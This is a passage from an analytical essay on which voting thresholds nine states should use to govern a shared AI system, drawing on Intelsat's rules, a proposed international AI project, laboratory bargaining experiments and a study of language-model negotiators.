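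Even a small chance of such a defeat adds up over repeated votes. If the nine members vote ten times on the alignment target, with the same even odds as before, the chance that at least one change passes over a given member's opposition is 87% under simple majority, 16% if seven votes are required, and zero under unanimity. Most unwelcome changes would not be disasters, but a member that fears even one disaster will care more about these figures than about how often it wins.

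A higher threshold may not be enough to protect the alignment target if a bare majority still controls everything else. Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, warns that power over budgets, appointments and emergencies can make a stricter constitutional rule ineffective. Gafni uses Rae's measure to study groups that vote on their own voting rule. Simple majority is stable if the group can consider only rules that give members equal votes. Without that restriction, only dictatorship is stable in one version of the model. The bloc of five illustrates a possible reason, since its members could improve their odds by voting to disenfranchise the other four, and three of the five could later do the same to the other two.

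Rae foresaw part of this objection, noting that a conservative would probably give unwanted change more weight than unwanted inaction, which breaks his assumption of equal stakes and favours a higher threshold. But the effects of inaction can also be permanent. If one member blocks the repair of a fault and attackers use it to steal the weights, no later vote will get them back. Rae also describes a council with three chambers, where each chamber needed a two-thirds vote and then all three had to agree. He called this "a fine hedge against doctrinal error", provided that the existing doctrine was entirely correct. A veto over the alignment target is likewise a good hedge only if the existing target is entirely correct, and the first version is unlikely to be. Irreversibility therefore supports a veto only where a bad update would be harder to undo than a delay.

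## The case for supermajorities and different thresholds for different decisions

Rae's argument for simple majority assumes that an unwanted change is no worse than an unwanted delay. If changes tend to hurt their opponents more than they help their supporters, the same concern for members' average welfare supports a higher threshold, and simple arithmetic shows how much higher.

### Deriving a threshold from the stakes

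Suppose each supporter of an update gains b, each opponent loses c, and a share s of the members supports it. The update raises total welfare if the supporters' gains exceed the opponents' losses:

sb > (1 − s)c, or equivalently s > c/(b + c).

The threshold is one half when a supporter gains as much as an opponent loses. It rises to two thirds if an opponent loses twice what a supporter gains, and to three quarters if an opponent loses three times as much.

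Barberà and Jackson (2006), in *On the Weights of Nations*, proved a general version of this result for unions whose members have different numbers of votes. In their model, the best threshold depends only on the ratio of losses to gains, while the number of votes a country should have depends on how much its people stand to gain or lose. They calculated that the 73.9% threshold in the European Union's Nice Treaty would be best if losses were about three times gains, and the 65% proposed in 2003 if losses were 1.86 times gains. These ratios would justify the thresholds, but the actual stakes may have been quite different.

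For nine members with one vote each, the formula gives these thresholds:

| Votes required | Opponent's loss as a multiple of supporter's gain |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 to 1.25 |
| 6 | 1.25 to 2 |
| 7 | 2 to 3.5 |
| 8 | 3.5 to 8 |
| 9 | 8 or more |

In a group of nine, unanimity is right only if an opponent loses at least eight times what a supporter gains. Otherwise eight supporters gain more in total than the ninth member loses. In a group of n members the multiple is n − 1, so a veto becomes harder to justify as the group grows. The members don't need a precise estimate of how much more an opponent loses, because thresholds that require the same whole number of votes are equivalent, as *Optimal majority threshold in a stochastic environment* (2019) points out. With nine members, every multiple between 2 and 3.5 leads to a threshold of seven votes.

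The formula can also make a safety limit easier to add than to remove. Suppose each member that wants a limit on cyberattacks values it at 4 units, and each member that doesn't would lose 1 unit. Adding the limit raises total welfare if at least two members want it, though the group would still want to require five votes to avoid contradictory decisions. Removing it raises total welfare only if at least eight members want it gone.

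*Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) argues that the threshold should also rise with how well the status quo serves people. Ordinary majority and supermajority rules don't account for this, and the paper identifies no existing procedure that does. The nine members could try requiring seven votes to replace a version that works well, but only five once outside testers have confirmed a serious fault.

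*On the Optimal Majority Rule* reaches a related result by taking delay into account. Its model committee looks at random proposals until enough members approve one. Waiting for unanimity takes too long, but if the threshold is too low, poor proposals pass. The best share of votes required equals the probability that a given member gains more than the average. If seven members typically gain 1 unit each and two lose 2 units each, the average gain is a third of a unit. Seven of the nine gain more than that, so the committee should require about seven votes.

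### What the formula leaves out

Barberà and Jackson's model has no side payments and no logrolling (trading support on one decision for support on another). With either, members could rescue a good update that falls short of the threshold, or persuade a majority to drop a bad one. The theorem also assumes that preferences in different countries are independent. If they aren't, each country's vote is evidence about what people in the others want, and the best rule is much more complicated than a threshold.

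Somebody also has to estimate b and c before the vote. A member that expects to oppose changes has a reason to exaggerate its losses. If the true multiple is 3, seven votes are enough, but a member that persuades the others it is 8 gets a veto. Members that expect to propose changes have the opposite incentive. Even honest people may choose the wrong threshold. *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority* reports experiments in which subjects adjusted their voting rules in the right direction when one side had more at stake, but not far enough to protect minorities adequately. Diplomats may do better, but the result is a reason to worry that founders would set the threshold too low.

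The formula also averages over outcomes, so it gives a certain loss of 10 units the same weight as a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing 1,000, although a state might recover from losing 10 and never from losing 1,000. The members could give permanent losses extra weight, but they would have to do the same for permanent harm from delay.

### How international organisations came to use several thresholds

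States have long accepted majority decisions on some subjects and refused them on others. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal review that relies partly on conversations with language models, describes how this developed. Early international organisations required unanimity because governments thought that imposing a decision on a state violated its sovereignty. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, unions that handled technical matters began to use majority voting, because unanimity was impractical for them and their powers were narrow enough that states could tolerate being outvoted. The technical experts who often ran these unions also accepted majority decisions more readily than diplomats did.

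Majority voting spread after the First World War, and organisations that managed commodity trade began to weight votes by imports and exports. In the decades after the Second World War, about 45% of international organisations used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting.

These figures don't show how much the rules vary within many organisations. The World Health Organization decides most matters by simple majority but needs two thirds for amendments and budgets. The International Monetary Fund requires 70% of its weighted votes for investment decisions and 85% for amendments, which gives the United States a veto over amendments. European Union governments pass most laws with 55% of states representing 65% of the population, but need unanimity on tax and security. The strictest rules usually apply to money, security and changes to the founding agreement.

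A shared AI would fit more than one of these precedents. Routine retraining resembles the work of the technical unions, but control of a system that could shift military power is closer to the work of security organisations, which use unanimity more often. Separate thresholds would let members treat the two differently.

### Intelsat and a plan for an international AI project

Forethought's plan for an international AI project, by the philosopher William MacAskill, is modeled on Intelsat, which was founded in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites. Under Intelsat's interim rules, if members could not agree unanimously, a key decision needed the votes of the United States and of members holding another 12.5%, which required some European support. After 60 days, the United States plus 8.5% was enough to decide budgets, contracts, launches and the type of satellite. No European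 votes were needed to reach that threshold, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them indefinitely.

Under the permanent agreement, printed in the United Nations Treaty Series (1981), Intelsat's board had to seek unanimity first. If that failed, a substantive decision needed either two thirds of the weighted votes, cast by at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors, regardless of the weight of their votes. No governor could cast more than 40% of the votes.

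For major decisions such as a new alignment target, the AI plan requires two thirds of the votes and six of the nine founders. The United States, with its 52%, could block any of these alone, since everyone else would hold at most 48% of the votes. Any four founders could also block them, because only five would be left. If the eight other founders split their 15% of the equity equally, four of them could block a new alignment target with a combined 7.5%.

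On Intelsat's board, a proposal could pass by meeting either test, so the largest member could not stop something that nearly all the others wanted. Under the AI plan, a major decision has to pass both tests, and the largest member can stop it.

The two-thirds test may restrain the United States less than it appears to. New members could buy 23% of the equity, but companies among them would get no votes. If companies bought all 23% and their shares didn't count toward the total, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, and would pass the test alone. Only the founders' test would then limit its power, and the draft treaty in the plan's appendix omits that test. Under the treaty's wording, the United States could then rewrite the AI's constitution without any other country's consent.

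The plan also has physical safeguards. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and decrypting them would require two thirds of the founders. The leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches in the data centres. If any one leader could use a switch alone, a founder that lost a vote could still shut down the AI, which would be a much blunter veto than any in the voting rules.

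MacAskill favors an American majority partly for speed and partly because the United States leads in AI and would probably dominate without an international project. The higher threshold for the most important decisions is meant to limit American power over them. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) adds reasons for fixed, weighted votes. One vote per country would give people in around 100 small countries at least 100 times the voting power of an American, while voting by population might let a country seize control by creating huge numbers of digital citizens.

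These are good reasons to expect that the United States would reject equal votes, but they don't show that 52% is the right share. By Barberà and Jackson's standard, the United States should have a majority of the votes only if its people have more at stake than those of all the other members combined. The size of its investment is at best a rough guide to how much its people have at stake.

### Consensus without unanimity

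A group can also allow a fixed number of dissenters. With nine members, allowing one dissenter is the same as requiring eight ninths of the votes. With 27 members, allowing one dissenter would require 26 votes, whereas eight ninths would be 24. Flater (2024), in *Measuring social consensus*, found no definitive example of the fixed-number rule in practice, although Intelsat's "all but three" route worked this way. A fixed share can also become more demanding. Dixon and Holden (2009), in *Amending the Constitution*, show that the supermajorities needed to amend the United States constitution have in effect become stricter as the voting bodies have grown. A group governing a shared AI could have the same problem if it admits new members.

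The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, has no fixed threshold. Its working groups look for "rough consensus", and the chair judges whether they have reached it, sometimes by asking participants to hum. Flater reports that 51% is too little under the official guidelines. A later advisory document argues that the soundness of the technical case matters more than the number of people on each side, so five people might prevail over a hundred. The International Organization for Standardization expects its committee leaders to try to resolve sustained opposition, but does not give opponents a veto.

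Rough consensus could help members of a shared AI deal with a holdout, meaning a member that would gain from an update but withholds consent in order to be paid for it. A holdout would have to invent a technical objection, while a sincere objector would already have one. But rough consensus gives great power to whoever judges whether it has been reached. Nine states might trust a chair to decide whether a patch works. They would be much less likely to let the chair rule that one of them had no good reason to oppose a new alignment target.

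### Recording the minority's version

*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes different levels of protection within the text a national AI model learns from, using Denmark as its example. Foundational commitments, particularly to human rights and democratic values, would stay relatively fixed, while operating rules would be open to regular revision.

Each provision would also have a status. It is "settled" if deliberation leads to agreement, "underdetermined" if the drafters choose to leave it for later interpretation, and "contested" if a group still disagrees about values after informed discussion. For a contested provision, the constitution records a main version and one or more minority versions, all with equal standing. The same body writes every version so that the minority's text is drafted as well as the majority's.

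Among nine states, letting the model's behavior vary by country could reduce the harm to a member from losing a vote (c in the formula). If seven members prefer one way of answering questions about religion and two prefer another, the model could follow the majority's version by default and the minority's version in those two countries. The two would then have less need for a high threshold. This would not work for a limit on cyberattacks, because a limit that two countries could switch off would not protect the others.

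Beltoft and colleagues ask which revisions should need a higher threshold but leave the question open, and their computer simulation doesn't resolve it. In the simulation, a 50-seat committee of developers and citizens admits a new provision if at least half its members agree, and a random fifth of settled provisions become permanent. A harmful provision that gets past the committee may therefore become permanent by chance.

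With half the seats reserved for developers, the process withstood attempts to insert harmful provisions until more than 55% of citizens were malicious. When at least three quarters of citizens were malicious, the typical constitution was almost entirely harmful if developers held a quarter of the seats and almost entirely sound if they held three quarters. But the simulation assumed that all the developers were honest, and nine rival states may have no group that they all trust to fill that role.

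### Who decides which threshold applies

Even if nobody can change the thresholds, members can dispute which one applies, just as they could dispute the grounds for a limited veto. Suppose ordinary updates need five of nine votes and fundamental updates need seven. If any five members can classify an update, the group in effect has only one threshold, because five votes are enough for everything. The same is true if any three members can insist on the higher threshold, because every disputed update then needs seven votes.

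Intelsat's agreement distinguished procedural matters from substantive ones and had two ways of settling disputes over which was which. In the assembly of member states, a simple majority decided, so a majority could in principle avoid the two-thirds rule for substantive matters by calling a matter procedural. On the board, the chairman decided, and only two thirds of the governors present could overrule him. A minority that relied on the higher threshold for protection would have had little chance of getting that many votes.

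MacAskill's plan lists the major decisions but names nobody to interpret the list. The list includes "fundamental aspects" of the model specification, which leaves the rest of the specification to the United States. If classifying an update is an ordinary decision, the United States could also decide what is fundamental. The list could also delay safety fixes. It includes deployment, so if a repaired version counts as a new model, an urgent patch would have to wait for six founders to agree.

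Treaties can sort changes by the text they alter. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues cite, makes technical changes easier to approve than amendments, and their draft treaty on superintelligence also has two approval procedures. AI updates are harder to sort this way, because retraining can change behaviour without changing the written principles. An update that engineers describe as a speed improvement might also make the model less willing to criticise one member's government.

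The members could instead classify updates by their effects. Before a vote, testers would ask the old and new versions the same questions, including many about privacy, equal treatment and safety limits. If the answers on these protected subjects changed by more than an agreed amount, the update would need seven votes. The members would choose the questions and the cut-off before they knew which updates would be affected. This would make it harder for five members to relabel a change they already wanted, but testers could miss an effect that their questions did not cover.

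A right of appeal would catch some of these cases, but moving too many routine updates to the higher threshold would stop more fixes from passing. If each member independently supports a fix with probability 0.8, the fix passes 98% of the time when it needs five votes and 74% of the time when it needs seven. Appeals can also overwhelm the people who hear them. When malicious citizens in Beltoft and colleagues' simulation disputed every provision they reviewed, the committee had an average backlog of 2,737 items and recognised fewer than half of the genuine disagreements.

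One compromise would be to give each member two appeals a year and require every appeal to name the protected clause at risk. A panel approved in advance by at least seven members would rule on each appeal by a fixed deadline. Members would then have a reason to save their appeals for changes that seriously threatened them, although a majority might try to use up a rival's appeals by proposing alarming updates it never meant to pass.

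## What reaching agreement costs: experiments with people and with AI negotiators

The nine-member example ranked a seven-vote rule above unanimity because its assumed decision costs rose steeply near nine votes. If real groups find unanimity only a little slower than majority rule, a veto protects members with little drawback, but the drawback is large if they often fail to agree. Economists have tried to measure how the two rules differ by paying people to bargain in laboratories, usually over a sum of money that shrinks the longer they take.

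### The Baron–Ferejohn game

Most of these experiments use a game that David Baron and John Ferejohn published in 1989. A randomly chosen player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and everyone votes. If enough players vote yes, everyone collects their share and the game ends. If not, the sum shrinks and a new random draw picks the next proposer.

For example, three players might divide a sum that shrinks by 10% after each failed round. If a proposal fails, 90% of the money is left and all three have the same chance of proposing next, so each can expect a third of it, or 30% of the original sum. A player should accept 30% now. Under majority rule, the proposer needs only one other vote, so they give one player 30%, keep 70% and give the third player nothing. Under unanimity, the proposer gives each of the others 30% and keeps 40%. The theory predicts that the first proposal passes without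 delay under both rules.

If n members are dividing money and a fraction δ of it survives a failed round, the price of a vote is δ/n of the money. A proposer who needs k votes, including its own, keeps 1 − (k − 1)δ/n. With nine members and a 10% loss per round, each vote costs 10% of the money, so the proposer would keep 60% under simple majority, 40% under seven of nine and 20% under unanimity.

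In this theory, the threshold determines who gets the money but doesn't affect how long agreement takes. This contradicts Buchanan and Tullock's view that a veto encourages members to hold out. The theory rules out holdouts by assuming that everyone knows exactly what a refusal is worth and that nobody can gain by seeming stubborn.

### More votes to collect, and tougher voters

Miller and Vanberg tested the prediction in 2013 with 48 Oxford students, who bargained in groups of three over £20 that shrank by 10% after each failed round. Each student played 15 times, always with new partners. To collect more data, the experimenters had each player write a proposal and vote on all three, and a computer then picked the one that counted.

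In the first round, 87% of proposals passed under majority rule and 70% passed under unanimity. The gap could arise simply because unanimity requires more yes votes. If each of the two other players independently says yes 80% of the time, at least one agrees 96% of the time, but both agree only 64% of the time. Having a veto might also make each voter less willing to accept a given proposal.

Miller and Vanberg found evidence of the second cause as well. When a player was offered about 30%, the level at which refusing in theory gains nothing, 48% refused under majority rule and 64% under unanimity. Above 31%, about nine in ten accepted under both rules. They suggest that a player who refuses a low offer under majority rule may be left out of the next one, while a player with a veto can't be. In the few refusals they could follow up, the average offer rose from 28% to 32%, but of a smaller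 sum, so the player gained only about 16p.

The failures cost little because the money shrank slowly. Counting only the first round, unanimity wasted 3% of the sum on average and majority rule 1.3%, a difference of 34p in £20, or about 11p per player. But in the last ten games, more than three quarters of the proposals under majority rule gave one player nothing, whereas nearly every proposal under unanimity gave each player at least 30%. Because the players were dividing a fixed sum, the others gained whatever an excluded player lost. Someone who cared only about the average would therefore have preferred majority rule, but a player who wanted to avoid the risk of getting nothing might have been willing to pay 11p for a sure share.

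The comparison would change if each failed round did more harm, as it might when nine members are arguing over how to repair a fault that attackers are already using. It would also change if only some members had a veto. In an earlier experiment that Miller and Vanberg describe, one of three players could veto the majority's decisions. That player took a larger share, and agreement took longer. Under Forethought's plan, the United States would be in much the same position as that player on major decisions.

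### Larger groups, and a prediction that failed

Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, compared groups of three with groups of seven to test Buchanan and Tullock's claim about group size. There were 101 participants, and the money now halved after every failed round. These are the shares of first-round proposals that passed:

| Rule | Three players | Seven players |
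|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 88% | 75% |
| Unanimity | 74% | 67% |

Agreement was harder in the larger groups and, at both sizes, under unanimity. Miller and Vanberg had expected the extra difficulty of unanimity to grow with the group, but it did not. The gap was 14 percentage points with three players and 8 with seven. The data are too noisy to show that the gap narrows, but they show no sign of the steep rise that Buchanan and Tullock predicted. Seven is far short of the "groups of substantial size" they had in mind, but it is close to nine.

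Miller and Vanberg also expected voters to be tougher under unanimity and in larger groups, but neither effect appeared overall once they accounted for what each voter had been offered. In groups of seven, voters offered less than an equal share were more willing to accept it under unanimity (75% did) than under majority rule (51%). The toughness seen in 2013 reappeared only in groups of three, and only for low offers.

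Much of the difficulty of reaching unanimity comes simply from needing many yes votes at once. In the groups of seven under unanimity, players voted yes to other people's proposals 91% of the time, but a proposal passed only if all six others voted yes. If their votes had been independent, 57% of proposals would have passed. In fact 67% did, presumably because the no votes clustered on the same bad proposals. With eight other members, each as likely to vote yes as these players and voting independently, only 47% of proposals would pass.

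Proposers made agreement harder by asking for more in larger groups. Under unanimity, the average proposer demanded 1.07 times an equal share in groups of three and 1.28 times in groups of seven, and many voters rejected anything below an equal share. This is more hopeful for a shared AI than widespread stubbornness would be, because a proposer can consult every member and correct a greedy or careless draft before the vote.

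Both experiments compared only a bare majority with unanimity. They can't show whether agreement gets steadily harder to reach as the requirement rises from five votes to nine, or suddenly harder at the ninth, which matters a great deal to anyone choosing between eight and nine.

### Groups that chose their own rule

Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025), in *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, let 17 groups of five pick any voting threshold they liked. Each member had a favourite point on a grid, and the group had to agree on one point. Members started each round with $30 and lost money for every unit of distance between the group's point and their favourite. This loss represented external cost. The group also paid a fee for each vote the proposer collected, which represented decision cost.

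Before each round, the members saw the penalty and the fee, but not where their favourite points would be, and voted on how many yes votes a decision should need. Each group played nine rounds, one for each combination of three penalties and three fees. The table shows the average number of yes votes participants wanted to require.

| Penalty per unit of distance | Fee of $2 per vote | Fee of $1 | Fee of $0.50 |
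|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 2.18 | 2.49 | 2.78 |
| $0.25 | 2.16 | 2.53 | 3.06 |
| $0.50 | 2.31 | 2.66 | 3.66 |

People's choices roughly matched Buchanan and Tullock's theory. They wanted a stricter rule when votes were cheap and a bad outcome was expensive, and the average number of votes they wanted to require rose from 2.18 in the mildest case to 3.66 in the most serious. Raising the penalty fivefold added almost a full vote when the fee was 50 cents, but hardly changed what people wanted when it was $2. Members who find agreement expensive may therefore accept a weak rule even when they have a lot to lose.

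No group adopted unanimity. In seven of the nine conditions the average threshold was below three votes, so many participants were content to let a minority decide. The risk was limited because only one person could make proposals in each round, so two minorities could not pass contradictory decisions. Seven of the 153 rounds ended without agreement, which left everyone in the group with nothing. All seven happened under a rule requiring three or four votes.

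Hoffer and Niederjohn also report that groups earned more under easier rules. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the experiment charged for every vote, so five votes would have cost more than three even if all five members had agreed at once. The experiment shows how people choose a rule when they know that consent is costly, but it does not measure how hard consent is to get. The members also could not talk to or pay one another, whereas Buchanan and Tullock's case for unanimity relies on side payments.

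Keith Dougherty and colleagues (2014), whose voting game Hoffer and Niederjohn later used, tested which rule leads to efficient outcomes, where nobody can gain unless someone else loses. According to Hoffer and Niederjohn's summary, groups under majority rule reached efficient outcomes faster than groups under unanimity, left them no more often, and were more likely to end the game at one. This counts against the claim that unanimity is the surest route to changes that benefit everyone. A veto stops a group from accepting a change that hurts a member, but the group can then run out of time before adopting changes that would benefit all five members.

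Some evidence favors unanimity. Hoffer and Niederjohn also describe a study by James Walker and colleagues (2000), in which groups chose between majority rule and unanimity before dividing a shared resource. When members' preferences were symmetric, the groups that chose unanimity came closer to the largest possible total. However, groups may choose unanimity because they already expect to get along, which could explain the result.

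### When settling quickly is the mistake

All these experiments treat delay as waste, but a group should sometimes wait because the gains from an agreement may grow. In Eraslan and Merlo's *Majority Rule in a Stochastic Model of Bargaining*, the sum to be divided changes at random from round to round, and the proposer may pass instead of making an offer. They proved that a group that requires unanimity waits exactly as long as it should, while a group with any lower threshold may settle too soon.

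An experiment in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman, 2023) shows why. Three players start with $24 to divide. After each failed round, there is a 20% chance that the game ends and they all get nothing. Otherwise, the next sum is $24 or $48, with equal probability. A group that always waits for the $48 gets $32 on average, or about $10.67 each, so it should turn down the $24.

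Under unanimity, a proposer who wanted the group to settle for $24 would have to pay each of the other two players $10.67 and would keep only $2.67, so waiting is better. Under majority rule, the proposer can buy one vote for $10.67 and keep $13.33. Neither of these two players loses by settling, but the third gets nothing. Once players expect deals like this, waiting becomes even less attractive, because anyone who refuses one deal may be left out of the next.

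Agranov and colleagues ran this game with students in San Diego, who could chat freely before each proposal. They also ran a version where the larger sum was $96, and there the theory says that groups should wait under both rules. In both versions the groups with a veto were more patient:

| | Majority rule | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Let the $24 go, when $48 was possible | 54% | 80% |
| Let the $24 go, when $96 was possible | 73% | 95% |

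When $48 was possible, proposers passed up dividing the $24 about half the time under either rule. The difference came from the voters, who rejected 58% of the proposals to divide the $24 under unanimity and only 7% under majority rule. In almost half of the rejections under unanimity, a single player cast the deciding no vote and stopped the group from making a mistake, using the same power that lets one member block a good update.

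Majority groups still waited far more often than the theory predicts, perhaps because talking about fairness and equal shares reassured proposers that nobody would be cut out later. In the chat records, proposers under majority rule were more likely to pass after such talk. Under unanimity they didn't need the reassurance, and the final shares were almost always equal.

Patience did not always earn groups more money, though. Judging from the published shares of games that ended with each sum, groups won on average roughly $26 under unanimity and $27 under majority rule when $48 was possible, and about $56 and $48 when $96 was possible. The unanimity groups were unlucky in the $48 games, which ended at random more often than the intended 20%, but any group that waits takes that risk.

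Eraslan and Merlo's argument fits some decisions about a shared AI better than others. Suppose the nine members are dividing up computing time for the next ten years, and a much larger data centre may open soon. Five of them could lock in generous terms for themselves now, and a veto would help the group to wait. But the argument assumes that bargaining ends with the first agreement, and most updates to an AI can be revisited. If the members can vote again next month, the group loses much less by settling early. The argument also relies on the possibility that the sum to be divided will grow, whereas the benefit of fixing a security fault shrinks each day that attackers have to use it.

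### Language models at the bargaining table

States might hand some of this bargaining to AI agents, which can read every draft and exchange offers in seconds. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) tested how such agents behave under the two rules. In each game, one language model played three representatives, each instructed to get the best result for its own group. One of the three made a final offer from a fixed list of plans, and all three voted. If the offer failed, each group received a fallback payoff.

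The first experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In 12 of the games, the groups' interests conflicted, and exactly one of eight plans would leave all three groups better off than the fallback, which applied if the vote failed. Ali ran each game twice under majority rule and twice under unanimity. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, and each left at least one group worse off than the fallback. Under unanimity, only two of 24 passed, and both helped all three groups. In six other games, where the groups' interests were aligned, every offer passed under both rules.

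Buchanan and Tullock's two costs therefore also appear, in a rather extreme form, when AI models negotiate. People in the Oxford experiments passed at least 70% of proposals when three of them had to agree, but the tasks differed. People could divide their money however they liked, while the models had to find one good plan among eight.

The second experiment helps to explain the failures. Ali used another model, Qwen3-Next-80B, with a shorter list of four plans, and let the representative who stood to lose most from the proposer's favourite plan make a public request first. The payoffs in one game were:

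| Plan | Proposer | Requesting party | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| No agreement | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The proposer ignored the request and offered the plan that gave it 77 points. The requesting party would have lost 9 points under that plan, so it voted no, and all three parties got the outcome in the bottom row. This was a blunder even by selfish standards, because the proposer knew it needed three yes votes and could have had 57 points instead of 41.

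In 60 games, the proposer called a vote on a plan that helped everyone only six times. Ali then replayed the same games, this time showing the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan. Successful agreements rose from six to 31. A proposer choosing at random would have done about as well, since two of the four plans helped everyone.

The voters approved all 37 offers that benefited everybody, and the threatened party rejected all 83 that would have harmed it. That party had requested a deal that all three could accept in all 60 games, but a list of votes alone would make it look like the obstacle in every failed game. People could make the same mistake about a member of a shared AI if they judge it by its vetoes, and a public record of what each member proposed beforehand would help prevent this.

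These failures should be easy to fix, because the missing step was simple counting and both models, which date from 2025, are well behind the best current ones. An AI mediator could do much more of this kind of work for nine states. Ten disputed clauses with three possible wordings each make 59,049 possible versions of an update. Diplomats could never compare them all, but software could score every version for every member and list those that leave nobody worse off. It could also run candidate weights on each member's own tasks, so a ministry would know before the vote how the new version handles its cases.

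However, the games leave out the hardest part of the problem. All the payoffs were public, so no representative could exaggerate its losses. There was only one offer, so a voter had nothing to gain by refusing a good deal and waiting for a better one. Ali's results are good evidence that AI agents can miss agreements by proposing badly, but the games didn't test whether the same agents would hold out for more if there were a second round.

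### Why faster talks may not remove the motive to hold out

AI negotiators would probably help most where longer talks are more likely to collapse. In the experiment in Merkel and Vanberg's *Legislative bargaining with costly communication* (2020), every second of discussion raised the chance that the game would end before anyone could make a proposal. Unanimity led to longer talks and more breakdowns, but only when the players would receive different amounts if talks collapsed. The nine members of a shared AI would also fare differently after a collapse, since some could fall back on good models of their own and others could not. Agents that finished the same discussion in a minute would avoid much of the loss.

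But faster talks also reduce what a voter loses by refusing. In the Baron–Ferejohn game with three players, a voter should accept 30% of the money when a failed round destroys 10% of it. If faster talks cut that loss to 1%, the voter should refuse anything below 33%. Miller and Vanberg cite an earlier experiment in which first proposals failed more often when the money did not shrink at all. The effect may be small, because their own groups of three passed almost the same share of proposals under majority rule whether a failed round destroyed 10% of the money or half of it.

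A more serious difficulty arises if members can commit in advance to rejecting anything below a certain share. A government might promise its voters that it will hold to that minimum, or send a delegate without authority to accept less. Miettinen and Vanberg (2024), in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, added this tactic to the Baron–Ferejohn game. Before each round, every player announces a minimum share, which becomes binding with a fixed probability. Otherwise the player finds a reason to back out, such as new evidence, and can accept less.

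Under unanimity, it is always an equilibrium for every player to make the most aggressive demand possible, because no player can do better by backing down alone. Each is betting that all the others will be released from their promises while its own holds. The players can then agree only in a round where at most one promise binds. If each promise binds half the time, this happens in half of rounds with three players but in only 10 of 512 with nine, so nine players would need about 51 rounds on average.

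Under every lower threshold, even one that requires all but one of the players, these demands disappear and the first proposal passes. A proposer who can do without one vote will leave out the most expensive player. Nobody wants to be that player, so each undercuts the others until no demand is worth making. If this is right, the move from eight votes to nine changes the whole character of the bargaining. The experiments show nothing so dramatic, with 67% of first proposals passing unanimously in groups of seven. But those students were anonymous and had no voters at home to make promises to, as governments do. (Experiments on land purchase, where a buyer needs every owner's consent, come closer to testing the motive itself.)

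Faster rounds help in this model but don't solve the problem. An earlier version, Miettinen and Vanberg's *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (2023), concludes that unanimity is most damaging when there are many members and long gaps between sessions. As the gap shrinks towards zero, an outcome without delay becomes possible, but outcomes with delay remain possible too. Speed might not be enough because a government that has made a public promise may need an election or a new scientific finding before it can back down, and faster negotiation would not bring either one sooner.

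AI delegates could make the tactic stronger. A state could give its agent a fixed minimum, let the other members inspect the instructions, and give nobody the authority to change them during the talks. That would be a firmer promise than most ministers can make. Firm promises are not always harmful, though. In Miettinen and Vanberg's three-player game, asking for exactly a third each is an equilibrium only if promises bind at least 63% of the time, because a player who expects the others to be released from their promises is tempted to ask for more. Larger groups need a higher probability. Nine very firm agents might therefore settle at once on equal shares, or they might all demand too much and stay deadlocked for a very long time, and we can't tell which from the theory.

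In the nine-member cost example, requiring the ninth vote added 12 units of decision cost and removed 1 unit of external cost. For unanimity to be best, AI would have to shrink those 12 units to less than 1, which means cutting decision cost to below a twelfth of its original level at every threshold. Suppose 9 of the 12 units come from drafting, testing and meetings, and the other 3 from members holding out for a larger share. Even if AI eliminated the first 9 units, the remaining 3 would still exceed the 1 unit of external cost that the ninth vote removes.

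A much smaller saving would justify a higher threshold short of unanimity. If AI cut decision cost by a little over a quarter, the best rule in the example would move from seven votes to eight. Hoffer and Niederjohn's participants also chose a higher threshold each time votes became cheaper, but they never chose unanimity.

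## How holdouts extract payment, and what limits them

Suppose an update is worth 10 units to each of nine members, and all nine must agree. Eight vote yes. The ninth would also gain 10, but it refuses to agree unless the others pay it. The other eight would lose 80 units between them if the update failed, so they are better off paying anything less than 80. If they settle on 70, each of the eight pays 8.75 and keeps 1.25, while the ninth ends up with 80, its own gain of 10 plus the payment.

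The refusal is partly a bluff, since the ninth member also loses 10 if the talks collapse. How much it gets depends on who loses less by waiting. A member with a good model of its own can hold out longer than one whose hospitals depend on the shared version. The eight would have to pay more if the AI's existing rules were about to expire, because they would then be paying to keep the whole system running.

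If two members refuse and each demands 70, they ask for 140 units from seven members who together gain only 70. The seven can't pay, so the update fails and everybody loses 10, including the two who refused. Two holdouts could still get a deal by asking for less than 35 each, and three by asking for less than 20 each, but none of them knows beforehand how many others will refuse.

The reward for being the only holdout is large enough to tempt others. A member that votes yes gets at most 10, while one that demands 70 and is the only holdout gets 80. If members can't lower their demands afterwards, refusing is the better bet for any member that sees even a 2% chance that nobody else will refuse. *Collective Holdup*, by Iaryczower and Oliveros, describes a related problem in a model where one proposer bargains with several parties in turn. When the proposer is willing to pay a lot, strengthening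 the other parties' bargaining position causes delay and leaves those parties worse off. If the problem is severe enough, they would rather give up much of their power.

Under a seven-of-nine rule, seven willing members can pass the update without the other two. All nine use the same weights, so everyone gains 10 and the holdouts receive no payment. The rule can also limit payments when there are too many holdouts to bypass. If three refuse, the remaining six need one more vote, which any of the three can supply. If one asks for 20, another can ask for 15, and the price should fall towards zero as they undercut each other. It stays high only if the three bargain as a bloc, when they could ask the six for up to 60.

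Governments would often ask for something other than money. A member might accept that a security fix is sound and still block it until the others agree to build the next data centre on its territory. Some of these trades benefit the group. If the member gains 15 units from the concession and the others lose 12, they should probably grant it anyway. If they lose 40, they may still give in because the fix is worth 80 to them, but the concession then leaves the group as a whole 25 units worse off. A bad concession destroys value that a cash payment would only transfer between members, and it may last long after the fix is obsolete.

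### Why private information makes this worse

The ninth member can hide what an update is worth to it, so the other eight may not know when it is bluffing.

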